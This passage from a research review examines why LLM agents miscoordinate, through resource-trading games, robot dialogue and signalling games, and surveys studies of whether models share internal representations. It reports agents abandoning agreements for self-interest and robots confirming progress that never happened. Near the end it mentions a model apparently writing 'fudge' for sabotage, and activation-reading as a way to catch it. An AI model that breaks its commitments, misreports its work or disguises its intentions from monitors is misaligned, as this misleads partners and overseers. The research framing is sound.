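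### A game of wood and stone

When two models work together, there may be no person in the conversation to notice a problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) devised a game that records what two agents say to each other, what they write in private notes and what they finally do.

The agents buy from a shared stock. In one version it contains 10 units of wood at $1 each, 10 of stone at $1.50 and 6 of gold at $3. Each agent has $18 to spend per round on at most two kinds of resource. It also has three private projects, such as one that turns two units of stone into 6 points. Each agent can send up to five messages, and then both place their orders at the same time. If together they order more of any resource than the stock contains, both get nothing for that round. A game lasts four rounds.

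Yao and colleagues measured how far the agents' interests conflict by dividing the best joint reward by the sum of what each agent could earn with the whole stock to itself. If each of two agents could earn 18 points alone, but together they could earn no more than 18, the ratio is 18 ÷ 36 = 0.5, the strongest conflict in the study. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best result at once.

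Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played in six pairings, three of which matched a model with a copy of itself. Each pairing played ten games in each of 12 conditions, which makes 720 games and 2,880 rounds.

The researchers used only problems that every model had solved alone, in a single attempt, when it could see both agents' projects. Every model could therefore do the arithmetic. This doesn't entirely rule out weak reasoning, because predicting what a partner will do also takes reasoning, and a model that solves a problem once may fail the next time.

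Another comparison tested pairs of agents with and without messages. When the agents' interests conflicted strongly, pairs earned 18.0 per cent of the best joint reward without messages and 63.2 per cent with them. When their interests were fully compatible, messages raised the figure from 56.8 to 87.2 per cent. These figures cover only pairs in which both agents were the same model. Gains this large would be hard to explain if the agents had meant different things by most of their words.

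Even so, in 15.7 per cent of rounds across the full set of games, agents ordered more than the stock contained. However, 81.7 per cent of games included at least one round with the best possible joint result. Each pair had four chances, which makes this less impressive, but it still shows that most pairs could understand each other well enough to carry out an ideal plan.

The pairings also allow a rough test of whether differences in meaning were a major problem. Two copies of a model have had the same training, so they should use words more similarly than two different models do. If differences in meaning greatly reduced the agents' rewards, copies should do better than mixed pairs. The table gives the share of the best joint reward that each mixed pair earned and, in brackets, the average share the same two models earned when each played with a copy of itself.

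| Mixed pair | Strong conflict | Some conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 79.8% (66.0%) | 89.7% (82.5%) | 97.9% (92.6%) |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0% (62.5%) | 77.4% (73.4%) | 87.4% (85.1%) |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.8% (60.3%) | 74.1% (70.3%) | 85.1% (83.6%) |

The mixed pairs did better in all nine comparisons. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help agents coordinate when their interests conflict, and two copies of the same model may well be more likely to try to take the same resource. This advantage could hide a small loss in performance from differences in meaning, but probably not a large one. Such differences also had few chances to arise in the game, since the agents mostly talked about numbers of simple items.

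### Broken promises and two projects with one name

Yao and colleagues describe four ways in which pairs failed, and three of them have little to do with what words mean.

Some agents coordinated less well without a shared history. When the researchers wiped one agent's memory after every round, GPT-5 mini reached the best joint result 6.3 percentage points less often and Qwen 7.7 points less often, though Claude did slightly better. Agents also stuck to early plans. In 339 rounds, a pair had a valid result that it could have improved on, and in 29.2 per cent of these it repeated the same orders. Finally, two agents can agree on what "five stone each" means and still be wrong to choose it. Agents requested equal amounts of a resource in 12.5 per cent of rounds, and about half of those rounds fell short of the best result.

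Yao and colleagues call the remaining failure mode a referential binding failure. It is the only one that directly concerns reference, the link between an expression and the thing it stands for. In this failure, an agent agrees to take one amount of something and then orders a different amount.

In one transcript, an agent's best project needed 1 stone and 5 wood, and its partner's best project needed 5 stone and 1 wood. Each project earned 9 points per run. The agent proposed this split:

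| | Agent's share | Partner's share | Total | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Wood | 8 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The partner accepted and ordered exactly its share, which would have given each of them 9 points. But the agent then worked out that with 10 wood it could run its project twice and earn 18, so it ordered 2 stone and 10 wood. Together they had ordered 12 wood from a stock of 10, so both got nothing.

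The researchers call this "proposer amnesia" and say that the agent's private notes contain no reference to the agreement. However, the agent estimates in those notes that its partner had taken 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", so it had not forgotten the whole conversation. It also showed no confusion about what "wood" or "8" meant. It may have forgotten its own promise, or it may have preferred 18 points to 9. Each agent had instructions to maximise its own reward, and the example of private reasoning in those instructions included the words "I should bluff". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to separate failures of grounding from rational self-interest.

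The project names are a better example of divergent meaning. Both agents had projects called "project_a", "project_b" and "project_c", but with different requirements. In one game, an agent said that project_c required two units of stone, and its partner replied that it needed five of gold. The name had two referents, like the two vast meadows on the giver's map, but this time both agents had stated their definitions. Each still treated its own list as the rules of the game, and they never resolved the disagreement, although their instructions said that the other party's projects had different requirements. They could have avoided the confusion by saying "your project_c" and "my project_c".

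Other agents handled the same problem better. One told its partner that there might be some confusion, explained what its own project_b needed and proposed a new split. The partner accepted, and they got the best possible joint result.

The researchers had language models label every round to see how common these problems were. "Misaligned mental models" means the agents were working from incompatible beliefs about the rules, the resources or each other's projects. "Agreement abandonment" means an agent broke a public commitment without warning.

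| Label | All rounds | Rounds with the best joint result | Rounds that overdrew the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned mental models | 21.4% | 17.1% | 38.8% |
| Agreement abandonment | 17.1% | 7.4% | 41.7% |

Both problems were much more common in rounds that overdrew the stock. But the model's labels agreed only moderately with a human check of 40 rounds (kappas of 0.53 and 0.63). "Misaligned mental models" is also much broader than differences in meaning, since it includes simple mistakes about how much stone was left.

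### Showing both agents everything

The researchers had GPT-5 mini and Qwen play another 120 games in which both agents could see all six projects before they started talking. If incompatible beliefs were the main obstacle, the agents should do far better in these games.

| Measure | Projects private | Projects visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that overdrew the stock | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best joint reward earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
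| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with agreement abandonment | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Inferior results that the pair then repeated | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Incompatible beliefs almost disappeared, but the agents reached the best result no more often than before. They still broke agreements at nearly the same rate. They were also twice as likely to repeat an inferior plan, perhaps because they settled on one early and saw no reason to reconsider it.

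The pair had fallen 20.4 per cent short of the best joint reward, and full information recovered 5.7 points of this, or 28 per cent of the loss. The other 72 per cent remained even when a judge could find almost no incompatible beliefs between the agents. This is the best evidence in the study that most of the lost reward had causes other than incompatible beliefs, although it comes from one pair of models. The 28 per cent also includes the benefit of knowing what the partner wants, so confusion over names can explain only part of it.

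### Two robots in one house

In the resource game, a judge has to interpret a partner's beliefs. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) could measure something more definite, because each agent kept a map of what it had seen.

Separate language models controlled a four-legged robot and a humanoid robot in a simulated house. The robots' household tasks included putting a toy pineapple next to some toy food and then moving both to the kitchen shelves. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects. The two started in different rooms, and each added rooms, furniture and objects to its private map as it explored. The researchers measured the overlap between the maps by dividing the number of things on both maps by the number on at least one, the same kind of ratio that gave Ana and Ben's networks a similarity of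 0.33.

The researchers compared no communication with two ways of sending messages. In one, sending a message took the place of a physical action. In the other, a robot could attach a message to any action. The researchers also varied whether the instructions told the robots to message sparingly or to talk more. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the last column, each robot's map also includes everything its partner had mentioned to it.

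| Condition | Messages per task | Tasks completed | Overlap of what they had seen | Overlap including what they had been told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0 | 70.6% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Costed, sparing | 3.8 | 52.9% | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Costed, encouraged | 4.2 | 47.1% | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Free, sparing | 13.4 | 41.2% | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Free, encouraged | 19.2 | 39.2% | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Robots that talked had less overlap between their maps and completed fewer tasks than silent ones. Among the four talking conditions, those with more messages had more overlap in the last column but fewer completed tasks.

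The silent robots' maps overlapped so much partly because the robots kept duplicating each other's work. When both were choosing what to do next, they picked the same action on the same object 94 per cent of the time. With messages in the costed design, this happened less than 2 per cent of the time. Robots that divide up a house should see different things, so lower overlap can be a sign of good coordination.

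The talking robots failed largely because they often talked about things neither had seen. In the costed design with sparing messages, they mentioned things 511 times. Only 59 mentions, or 12 per cent, told the receiver about something that the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. In 337 mentions, or 66 per cent, neither robot had seen the thing. Some of these were plans and others were made up. In a typical failure, one robot made a plan that relied on an object neither had found, the other confirmed progress that had never happened, and they stopped with the task unfinished.

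The last column, however, probably exaggerates how much talk made the robots' beliefs diverge. Suppose the robots have seen 9 things between them, including 6 that both have seen, and one tells the other about a lamp that neither has seen. The formula adds the lamp to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so the overlap falls from 6 ÷ 9 to 6 ÷ 10. If the sender believes its own message, the true figure is 7 ÷ 10, and the formula has counted a shared false belief as a difference. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür left out everything that neither robot had seen, talk increased the overlap in every condition, by between 0.06 and 0.19.

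These robots were therefore often wrong together, which is a different problem from using the same word for different things. Their software gave each object its own identifier, such as "counter_68", so they had little chance to confuse two counters. The overlap measure also covers only which things were on each map, so it can't show whether the robots agreed on what counts as a clean counter.

Success also fell by 37 points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large. The exact size of the drop is less certain. The study reports comparing 80 tasks, but four of the five success rates in its table are impossible with 80 tasks, while all five would fit 51. Its limit of 10,000 simulator steps per task also differs from the 2,000 given in a conference poster by Dongre and Hakkani-Tür.

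### Signals that seem natural

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cannot talk beforehand and have to guess how a stranger will read a signal. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points for a right guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light that Bob can see, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also give up 5 points to remove the wall, so that Bob sees the animal and they finish with 5. Either of them can also end the game for a point or less.

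The rules don't connect the light with either animal. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its private reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one reading, then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the "natural convention" was that "on" meant the dog. Each thought its own reading was the obvious one, so neither took the safe option. Their private reasoning shows a clear case of hidden divergence, in which the same signal meant the cat to Alice and the dog to Bob.

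The models should have been more cautious. If p is the probability that both read the light in the same way, using it earns an average of

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points.

This is better than the safe 5 points only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers with no convention have a p of about 0.5, so they average zero points.

Playing with a copy didn't reliably help. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time in ordinary games, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it knew that its partner was an identical copy. It apparently trusted the copy to share its interpretation, but when it played Alice in these games, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

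Shared words can help teammates coordinate if they suggest only one convention. In another card game, models wrote programs to play both parts, and the researchers paired programs that different models had written. These programs cooperated almost perfectly by matching letters and numbers in order, with A for 1 and C for 2. But order can suggest more than one convention. In the cat and dog game, some programs paired the cat with the light on, while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and paired the cat with off. Translation can also change alphabetical order, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

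Hayler and colleagues then designed games in which the words suggest one plan and the rewards suggest another. In the Semantic Selection Game, two players have to choose the same lever. One lever has a big red arrow pointing to it, and another gives a slightly higher reward of 1.01 points. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that followed the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher reward. Both models presumably understood what the arrow meant but differed in strategy, over whether to follow it.

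The Semantic Convention Game turns a similar choice into a real difference in meaning. Only Alice knows which of four columns will pay. She picks a row, and Bob has to work out the column from her choice. Each row can earn points in only two of the columns:

| Alice's row | Column worth 1 point | Column worth 1.01 points |
|---|---|---|
| A | first | third |
| B | second | first |
| C | third | fourth |
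| D | fourth | second |

Players can use an alphabetical code, in which A means the first column, B means the second and so on, and earn 1 point every time. Or they can use a code based on the more valuable column in each row, in which A means the third column, and earn 1.01. If the third column is the one that scores, an Alice using the value code picks A, but a Bob using the alphabetical code chooses the first column, and they earn nothing. Claude Opus 4.5 used the alphabetical code in three of six runs. Two players who each pick one of the codes at random will choose different codes half the time, and the better code earns at most 0.01 points more.

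Agents in these games could not ask questions, so the results probably overstate the problem for agents that can. Repetition alone helped a great deal. In a ten-round version of the signalling game, where the safe plan earns 50 points and a perfect score is 100, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 with a copy of itself and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. With a shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models tested in the cat and dog game consistently removed the wall, but both models in the ten-round game scored only the safe 50.

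### Sorting failures in larger systems

The games show that a difference in meaning can make agents fail, but they give little evidence of how often this happens in practice. To find that out, researchers have to study agents doing ordinary jobs such as programming. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of such work from seven popular frameworks, the software that organises a team of agents. They first studied 150 records closely and sorted the failures into 14 modes. Three annotators independently labelled 15 records and agreed very well (kappa 0.88). A language model then did most of the labelling, and its agreement with human labels was 0.77, according to the blog post *multi agent systems fail like organizations*.

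*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 41.8 per cent of failures were problems with the specification, 36.9 per cent were "inter-agent misalignment" and 21.3 per cent were poor checking. The figures for these three broad categories apparently come from an earlier set of about 200 records. Inter-agent misalignment covers agents that restart a conversation, withhold information or ignore what another agent says, as well as differences in meaning.

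*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same scheme to its own investigation agents and reports figures for individual modes. These figures don't establish the rates in other systems, but they help show how much depends on interpretation.

| Failure mode | Rate | Could a difference in meaning cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Going ahead without asking for clarification | 6.8% | Yes, if the agent settles on an unintended reading |
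| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | Yes, if it reads an instruction differently |
| Stepping outside its role | 1.5% | Yes, if it has a different idea of the role |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% | Possibly, if it has a different idea of the goal |
| Approving a wrong result | 9.1% | Possibly, if agents differ over "correct" |
| Stopping too early | 6.2% | Possibly, if agents differ over "finished" |
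| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | Usually not, though the two can look alike |
| Withholding information | 0.8% | No, the information is missing |
| Restarting the conversation or losing its history | 5.0% | No, the context is lost |
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | Probably not |

Another mode, a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action, accounts for 13.2 per cent of failures if we subtract the listed modes from their category's total. This mismatch occurs within one agent, so it isn't a difference in meaning between two agents. If each failure has only one label, the six modes that a difference in meaning could cause add up to 42.8 per cent. Not asking for clarification, the most direct candidate, accounts for 6.8 per cent. The true share could be anywhere below 42.8 per cent, because an agent that disobeys an instruction may have understood it.

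The annotators' high agreement doesn't narrow this range. They could all see that an agent had ignored a warning and label the failure the same way, but the record may not show whether the agent overlooked the warning or thought its wording meant something milder. To find differences in meaning, a taxonomy would need to record how each agent understood the message, as Li and colleagues did for the map conversations.

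Design faults can also look like failures of understanding. A checking agent that hasn't been told which tests to run may approve bad work, however it defines "correct". In a study of coding agents that Yao and colleagues cite, pairs performed 30 per cent below single agents, and vague messages and broken commitments turned up again. A pair could have these problems even if both agents used every term in the same way.

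On the other hand, the systems in Cemri and colleagues' collection may be unusually well protected against differences in meaning. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that their agents share a workspace and an orchestrator, the program that directs them. Its taxonomy covers agents that work for different people or organisations and keep private information. It adds failure modes missing from the earlier scheme, including "wording-driven discovery", whose name suggests the phrasing of a request can decide which agent gets the job. Differences over a word like "deadline" should be more common between companies than within one system.

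Most of the models in these studies are also old now. The blog post lists models from the GPT-4 series, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama in Cemri and colleagues' data, and the two robots ran on models about as old or older. Newer models probably forget less and make fewer careless errors, but they may not be better at recognising that a convention is missing. When Hayler and colleagues tested more recent models on the cat and dog game, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

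### How much of the failure comes from divergent meaning

In the resource game, players overdrew the stock in about 28 per cent of the rounds that the judge labelled as having incompatible beliefs, compared with 12 per cent of other rounds. If incompatible beliefs caused that whole difference, they caused about 100 of the roughly 450 overdrawn rounds, or 22 per cent. This rough estimate is too high if strong conflict encourages both incompatible beliefs and overdrawing, as it may. The estimate is similar to the 28 per cent of lost reward that GPT-5 mini and Qwen recovered when they could see each other's projects. Incompatible beliefs may therefore account for about a quarter of the failure, and divergent meaning in the strict sense, such as the confusion over "project_c", for only part of that. Broken promises and poor planning look like larger problems.

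The share of failures caused by teammates using the same words for different things is probably close to zero for the two robots, because unique identifiers made such mismatches unlikely and the robots mostly failed because they relied on false information. The share can be very large in the cat and dog game, because players lose the round if a light means "cat" to one and "dog" to the other. It can't be estimated from Cemri and colleagues' records.

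These results differ less because of the models than because of the words available to them. Agents that trade "8 wood" already use both terms in the same way, while agents that have to give a light a meaning, or that use the name "project_c" for two different projects, lack such shared terms. Real work contains both kinds of term, as well as words in between, such as "stable" and "finished", whose public meaning leaves some cases open. None of these studies tested such words in a joint task where each agent's understanding of them could be recorded.

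Counting failures also misses differences that have not yet caused harm. The judge found incompatible beliefs in 17 per cent of the rounds in which agents got the best possible joint result, where their scores gave them no reason to look for a problem.

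## Measurements of internal representations

With artificial networks, researchers can also look for differences that haven't yet affected a conversation or a result. They record a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each input. They can then check whether two networks represent the same things similarly, and whether networks that do so also use a word the same way.

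### Comparing distances

Researchers can't usually compare two networks number by number. One may have 1,000 units and the other 4,000, and the first unit in one has no special connection with the first unit in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, gets round this by comparing how each network relates the items to each other:

1. Show both agents the same items and record each agent's internal response to each one.
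2. For each agent, calculate the distance between its responses to every pair of items.
3. List the pairs in the same order for both agents and correlate the two lists of distances.

Researchers do something similar with human teams when they correlate two people's ratings of word pairs. An example with invented numbers shows what the result can miss. Two robots sort mushrooms. Each represents a mushroom as one number and labels it "edible" if the number is above zero.

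| Mushroom | Robot 1's number | Robot 1's label | Robot 2's number | Robot 2's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanterelle | 4 | edible | −6 | poisonous |
| Cep | 3 | edible | −4 | poisonous |
| Fly agaric | −2 | poisonous | 1 | edible |
| Death cap | −5 | poisonous | 4 | edible |

Four mushrooms make six pairs:

| Pair | Distance for Robot 1 | Distance for Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| chanterelle – cep | 1 | 2 |
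| fly agaric – death cap | 3 | 3 |
| cep – fly agaric | 5 | 5 |
| chanterelle – fly agaric | 6 | 7 |
| cep – death cap | 8 | 8 |
| chanterelle – death cap | 9 | 10 |

The two lists have a correlation of 0.98, or 1 if we correlate only the rank order of the distances, as many researchers do. Yet the robots disagree about every mushroom, and Robot 2 classifies death caps as edible. Its numbers are roughly a mirror image of Robot 1's. An exact mirror image would keep all the distances the same, because the distances don't record which end of the scale goes with the word "edible".

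Comparing the robots' labels would reveal this on the first mushroom they both labelled. A small difference in threshold, like the one over "stable", would not show up in the distances either, and it would be much harder to find by comparing labels.

### Two networks with a private code

An early study, *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018), used this method on networks that had learned to communicate. It repeated a game by Lazaridou and colleagues in which a sender and a receiver look at the same two photographs, such as one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. The sender knows which is the target and sends one of 100 symbols. The receiver sees the photographs in random order and has to pick the target. In a harder version, the receiver sees different photographs of the same two kinds of object.

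A separate network, already trained to recognise objects, first turned each photograph into a list of numbers that captures much of what the photograph shows. The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents on each version and compared the agents' representations with each other and with this input.

| Version and outcome | Pairs of agents | Sender and receiver | Sender and input | Receiver and input |
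|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs, success | 96 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Same photographs, failure | 4 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Different photographs, success | 19 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Different photographs, failure | 81 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

Successful partners' internal representations had become very similar to each other but had not stayed close to the input. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 in the sender's representations. For photographs of a cabin in a field and a telephone, the similarity rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender's representations.

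The researchers then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents trained on the same photographs still picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, and those trained on different photographs did so 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So the symbols can't have depended on recognising beavers. When the researchers made the other noise image the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99 per cent of cases. This suggests that the sender was comparing the two images, as a person might by saying "the darker one", rather than naming what was in either.

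An observer who noticed that a symbol often appeared with beavers could easily have mistaken it for the agents' word for "beaver". The similarity of 0.98 would not have shown the error, because it compares the agents only with each other. Even between the agents, similarity did not guarantee success, since the pairs that failed with different photographs still averaged 0.74. These were small networks trained only to win this game, so the result is weak evidence about current language models, which learn from human text.

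### Units named after human concepts

One way to discourage private codes is to build a network that has to work through human concepts. Koh and colleagues proposed this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of their model, g, turns an input x, such as a knee x-ray, into scores for concepts like "bone spurs". A second part, f, sees only these scores and predicts how severe the arthritis is:

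prediction = f(g(x))

A doctor could then read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes, but this works only if the score labelled "bone spurs" measures bone spurs.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* by building models with only one concept each. Predicting the arthritis grade from the true value of a single concept gave an average error of 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When both parts of the model were trained together, with one unit for the same concept, the error fell to between 0.44 and 0.50. This is close to the 0.42 of a model with all ten units, so the single unit must have carried information about the rest of the knee. Joint training encourages this because it rewards the first part for passing on anything that improves the final prediction.

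Margeloiu and colleagues also found that a unit for a bird's leg colour did not seem to respond to the legs. In their data, all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so the unit could have predicted leg colour from the species. They caution that the methods for locating what a unit responds to may not suit these models.

Training the two parts separately doesn't entirely solve the problem. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained one unit to detect the handwritten digit 4 and another to detect 5, using images that contained neither. The correct answer was always no, which doesn't indicate whether a digit is odd or even. Yet a second network, given only the two units' scores, correctly classified digits as odd or even 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

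The scores carried extra information because they were probabilities. Suppose the "4" unit scores a 9 at 0.02, because a 9 looks slightly like a 4, and scores a 0 at 0.0001. Both scores mean "not a 4", but the second network can use the difference. The researchers call this leakage. They still found it after adding a spare unit for missing concepts and after removing the correlations between units. Rounding the scores to yes or no does not fully prevent leakage either, because several yes-or-no answers together can reveal more about an input than their labels suggest.

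A leaky "bone spurs" unit also carries information about the rest of the knee. Its labels can still be right on every x-ray and match a doctor's own labels perfectly. But if the doctor lowers the unit's score to find out what the prediction would be without bone spurs, they may unknowingly remove the other information too.

Researchers have found a related problem, known as a reasoning shortcut, in systems that combine a network with fixed rules. Suppose a car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network learns only from whether the car stopped correctly. The network could label pedestrians as "red lights" and red lights as "pedestrians", and the car would still stop correctly. But if an ambulance used the same network with a new rule that allowed it to pass red lights, it would not stop for pedestrians. Labelling some pedestrians and red lights directly during training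 would expose the swap, while more examples of correct stops would not.

More recent work has made leakage easier to measure and discourage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a unit labelled "young" that had come to encode the name of a basketball team. Leakage like this is hard to spot because it doesn't directly harm performance. The paper's leakage score starts with the concepts that should be least useful for the task and measures how much better the learned units predict the answer than the true labels do. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains each unit to keep information only about its own concept.

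Neither method removes the reason that models leak. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the answer depended on three concepts, but the model had units for only two. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions from the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, while the leaky model scored 0.999. A designer who prevents leakage has to find the missing concept or accept a less accurate model. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that some designs let the final prediction draw on the input through a side channel that bypasses the named units.

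### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow and improve, even when one learns from images and another from text. If all capable models came to represent the world in the same way, differences in meaning between them might disappear without special training. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), the hypothesis assumes an ideal representation that reflects the true statistical structure of the world. Huh and colleagues tested it by checking whether different models place the same items close together.

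Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that such scores can rise with a model's size for two reasons unrelated to convergence:

- Larger models use longer lists of numbers. If a list has d numbers and the test has n items, many similarity measures give unrelated models a score that grows roughly in proportion to d ÷ n.
- Larger models have more layers, and researchers often report the best match between any two layers. Two models with 12 layers each offer 144 pairs to choose from, while two with 48 layers offer 2,304, so a high score by luck is more likely.

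To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the items, so that one model's response to a picture of a dog might be paired with the other's response to a sentence about a teapot. They repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers, many times with shuffled items, and counted only similarity above a level that shuffled items rarely reached.

After this correction, most of the convergence disappeared on measures that compare the overall pattern of distances between items. Models still agreed on which neighbours were nearest to a given item, but not on how near they were. Chance produces little agreement of this kind. If two unrelated models each list an item's k nearest neighbours among n items, their lists will have an average of k ÷ (n − 1) of their entries in common, or about 1 per cent for ten neighbours among 1,000 items.

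The question is still open. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting for the choice of the best layers can remove the signs of global convergence. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the models would be converging to.

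Even complete convergence between teammates' internal representations would not show that they mean the same things by their words. The two mushroom robots' representations, for example, have the same nearest neighbours, since both put the chanterelle next to the cep and the fly agaric next to the death cap. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that finding similar structures inside two models is not enough to establish what those structures represent.

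In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave language models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and truthfulness, and compared the models' internal representations using a common measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of models scored 0.906 on problems where they gave the same answer and 0.951 where their answers differed, so similar representations were not a sign that two models would agree.

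The link between similarity and disagreement may reflect problem difficulty, rather than similarity causing models to disagree. Models presumably give different answers more often on hard problems, which also produced higher similarity in general (0.897, against 0.830 for easy ones), although maths showed the reverse. A more serious problem with the measure is that untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Untrained networks have no meanings to share, so much of the score must reflect something other than shared meaning.

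### When a translation must exist

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study mathematically when an agent that doesn't know another agent's concepts can still be sure that its own can be translated into them.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts with a hidden variable, Λ. In one of the paper's examples, the parts are two well-separated chunks of gas in a container, and the hidden variable is the temperature. It meets two conditions, at least approximately:

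- Mediation means that for anyone who knows Λ, one part reveals nothing more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know the temperature, the molecules in one chunk tell us nothing further about those in the other.
- Redundancy means that each part is enough to work out Λ by itself, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). We can measure the temperature in either chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Their main theorem assumes that Alice's and Bob's variables both satisfy mediation. Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

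The proof starts from the fact that Bob's variable accounts for everything the two parts have in common. If both parts reveal Alice's variable, it is one of the things they have in common, so Bob's variable must contain it. For the converse, suppose Alice's variable is a function of any variable Bob could choose. He could choose the complete state of the first part, so the first part must reveal her variable. He could also choose the complete state of the second part, so the second part must reveal it too. Her variable is therefore redundant.

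The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails is more common in each. The two batches will nearly always agree. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias then has, on average, at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side is more common, compared with 1 bit for the outcome of a fair toss.

The theorem's assumptions exclude many of the difficult cases. Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, whereas the partners with different maps of the vast meadows did not. There may also be no natural latent. If only one transformer's readings show whether Substation 7 can carry a full load, that fact is not redundant across the substation's parts, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will translate.

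Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a translation exists, so the agents may use the same words for different things. If Alice says "bo" for hot and "ka" for cold, and Bob does the opposite, each agent's variable is still a function of the other's. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents have to find out which words go with which variables.

### Representations that a model can put into words

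Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied how representations lead to words in Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for directions in a model's activations that make it more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. To find them, they calculated

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) ÷ ∂h(t)

where h(t) is the internal state at one position in a text, and h_final(t′) is the state just before the output at that position or a later one. J therefore measures how a small change inside the model affects what it is about to say. The average covers 1,000 texts, which separates a general tendency to say a word from its role in one sentence.

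In one test, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the model's activations just before the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

Only a small part of a concept's representation had this effect. The researchers split the representations of various concepts into a part made up of these word directions, which typically accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the smaller part with that of another concept, the other concept's word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Replacing the rest did this in only 5 per cent, although the researchers had scaled both changes to the same size.

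The method can also detect concepts that the model doesn't mention. When the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the activations. But a concept can guide a model without its word appearing there. The model correctly continued a passage in the past tense with no sign of "past" in the activations. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place.

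These results show which representations lead a model to say a word, but not whether the model applies the word to the same things as people. The method names each direction after the word it produces. If the communications agent took "stable" to mean "fixed", the direction would still be labelled "stable". To detect the difference, a researcher would have to check whether a fragile substation activates that direction.

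The method might be more useful when a model's words differ from its private reasoning. OpenAI's o3 reportedly wrote "fudge" when it meant sabotage. If "sabotage" appeared in a model's activations as it wrote "fudge", a reader would have some warning. However, the method is approximate, and its basic form covers only words that the model handles as a single unit.

### What looking inside can add

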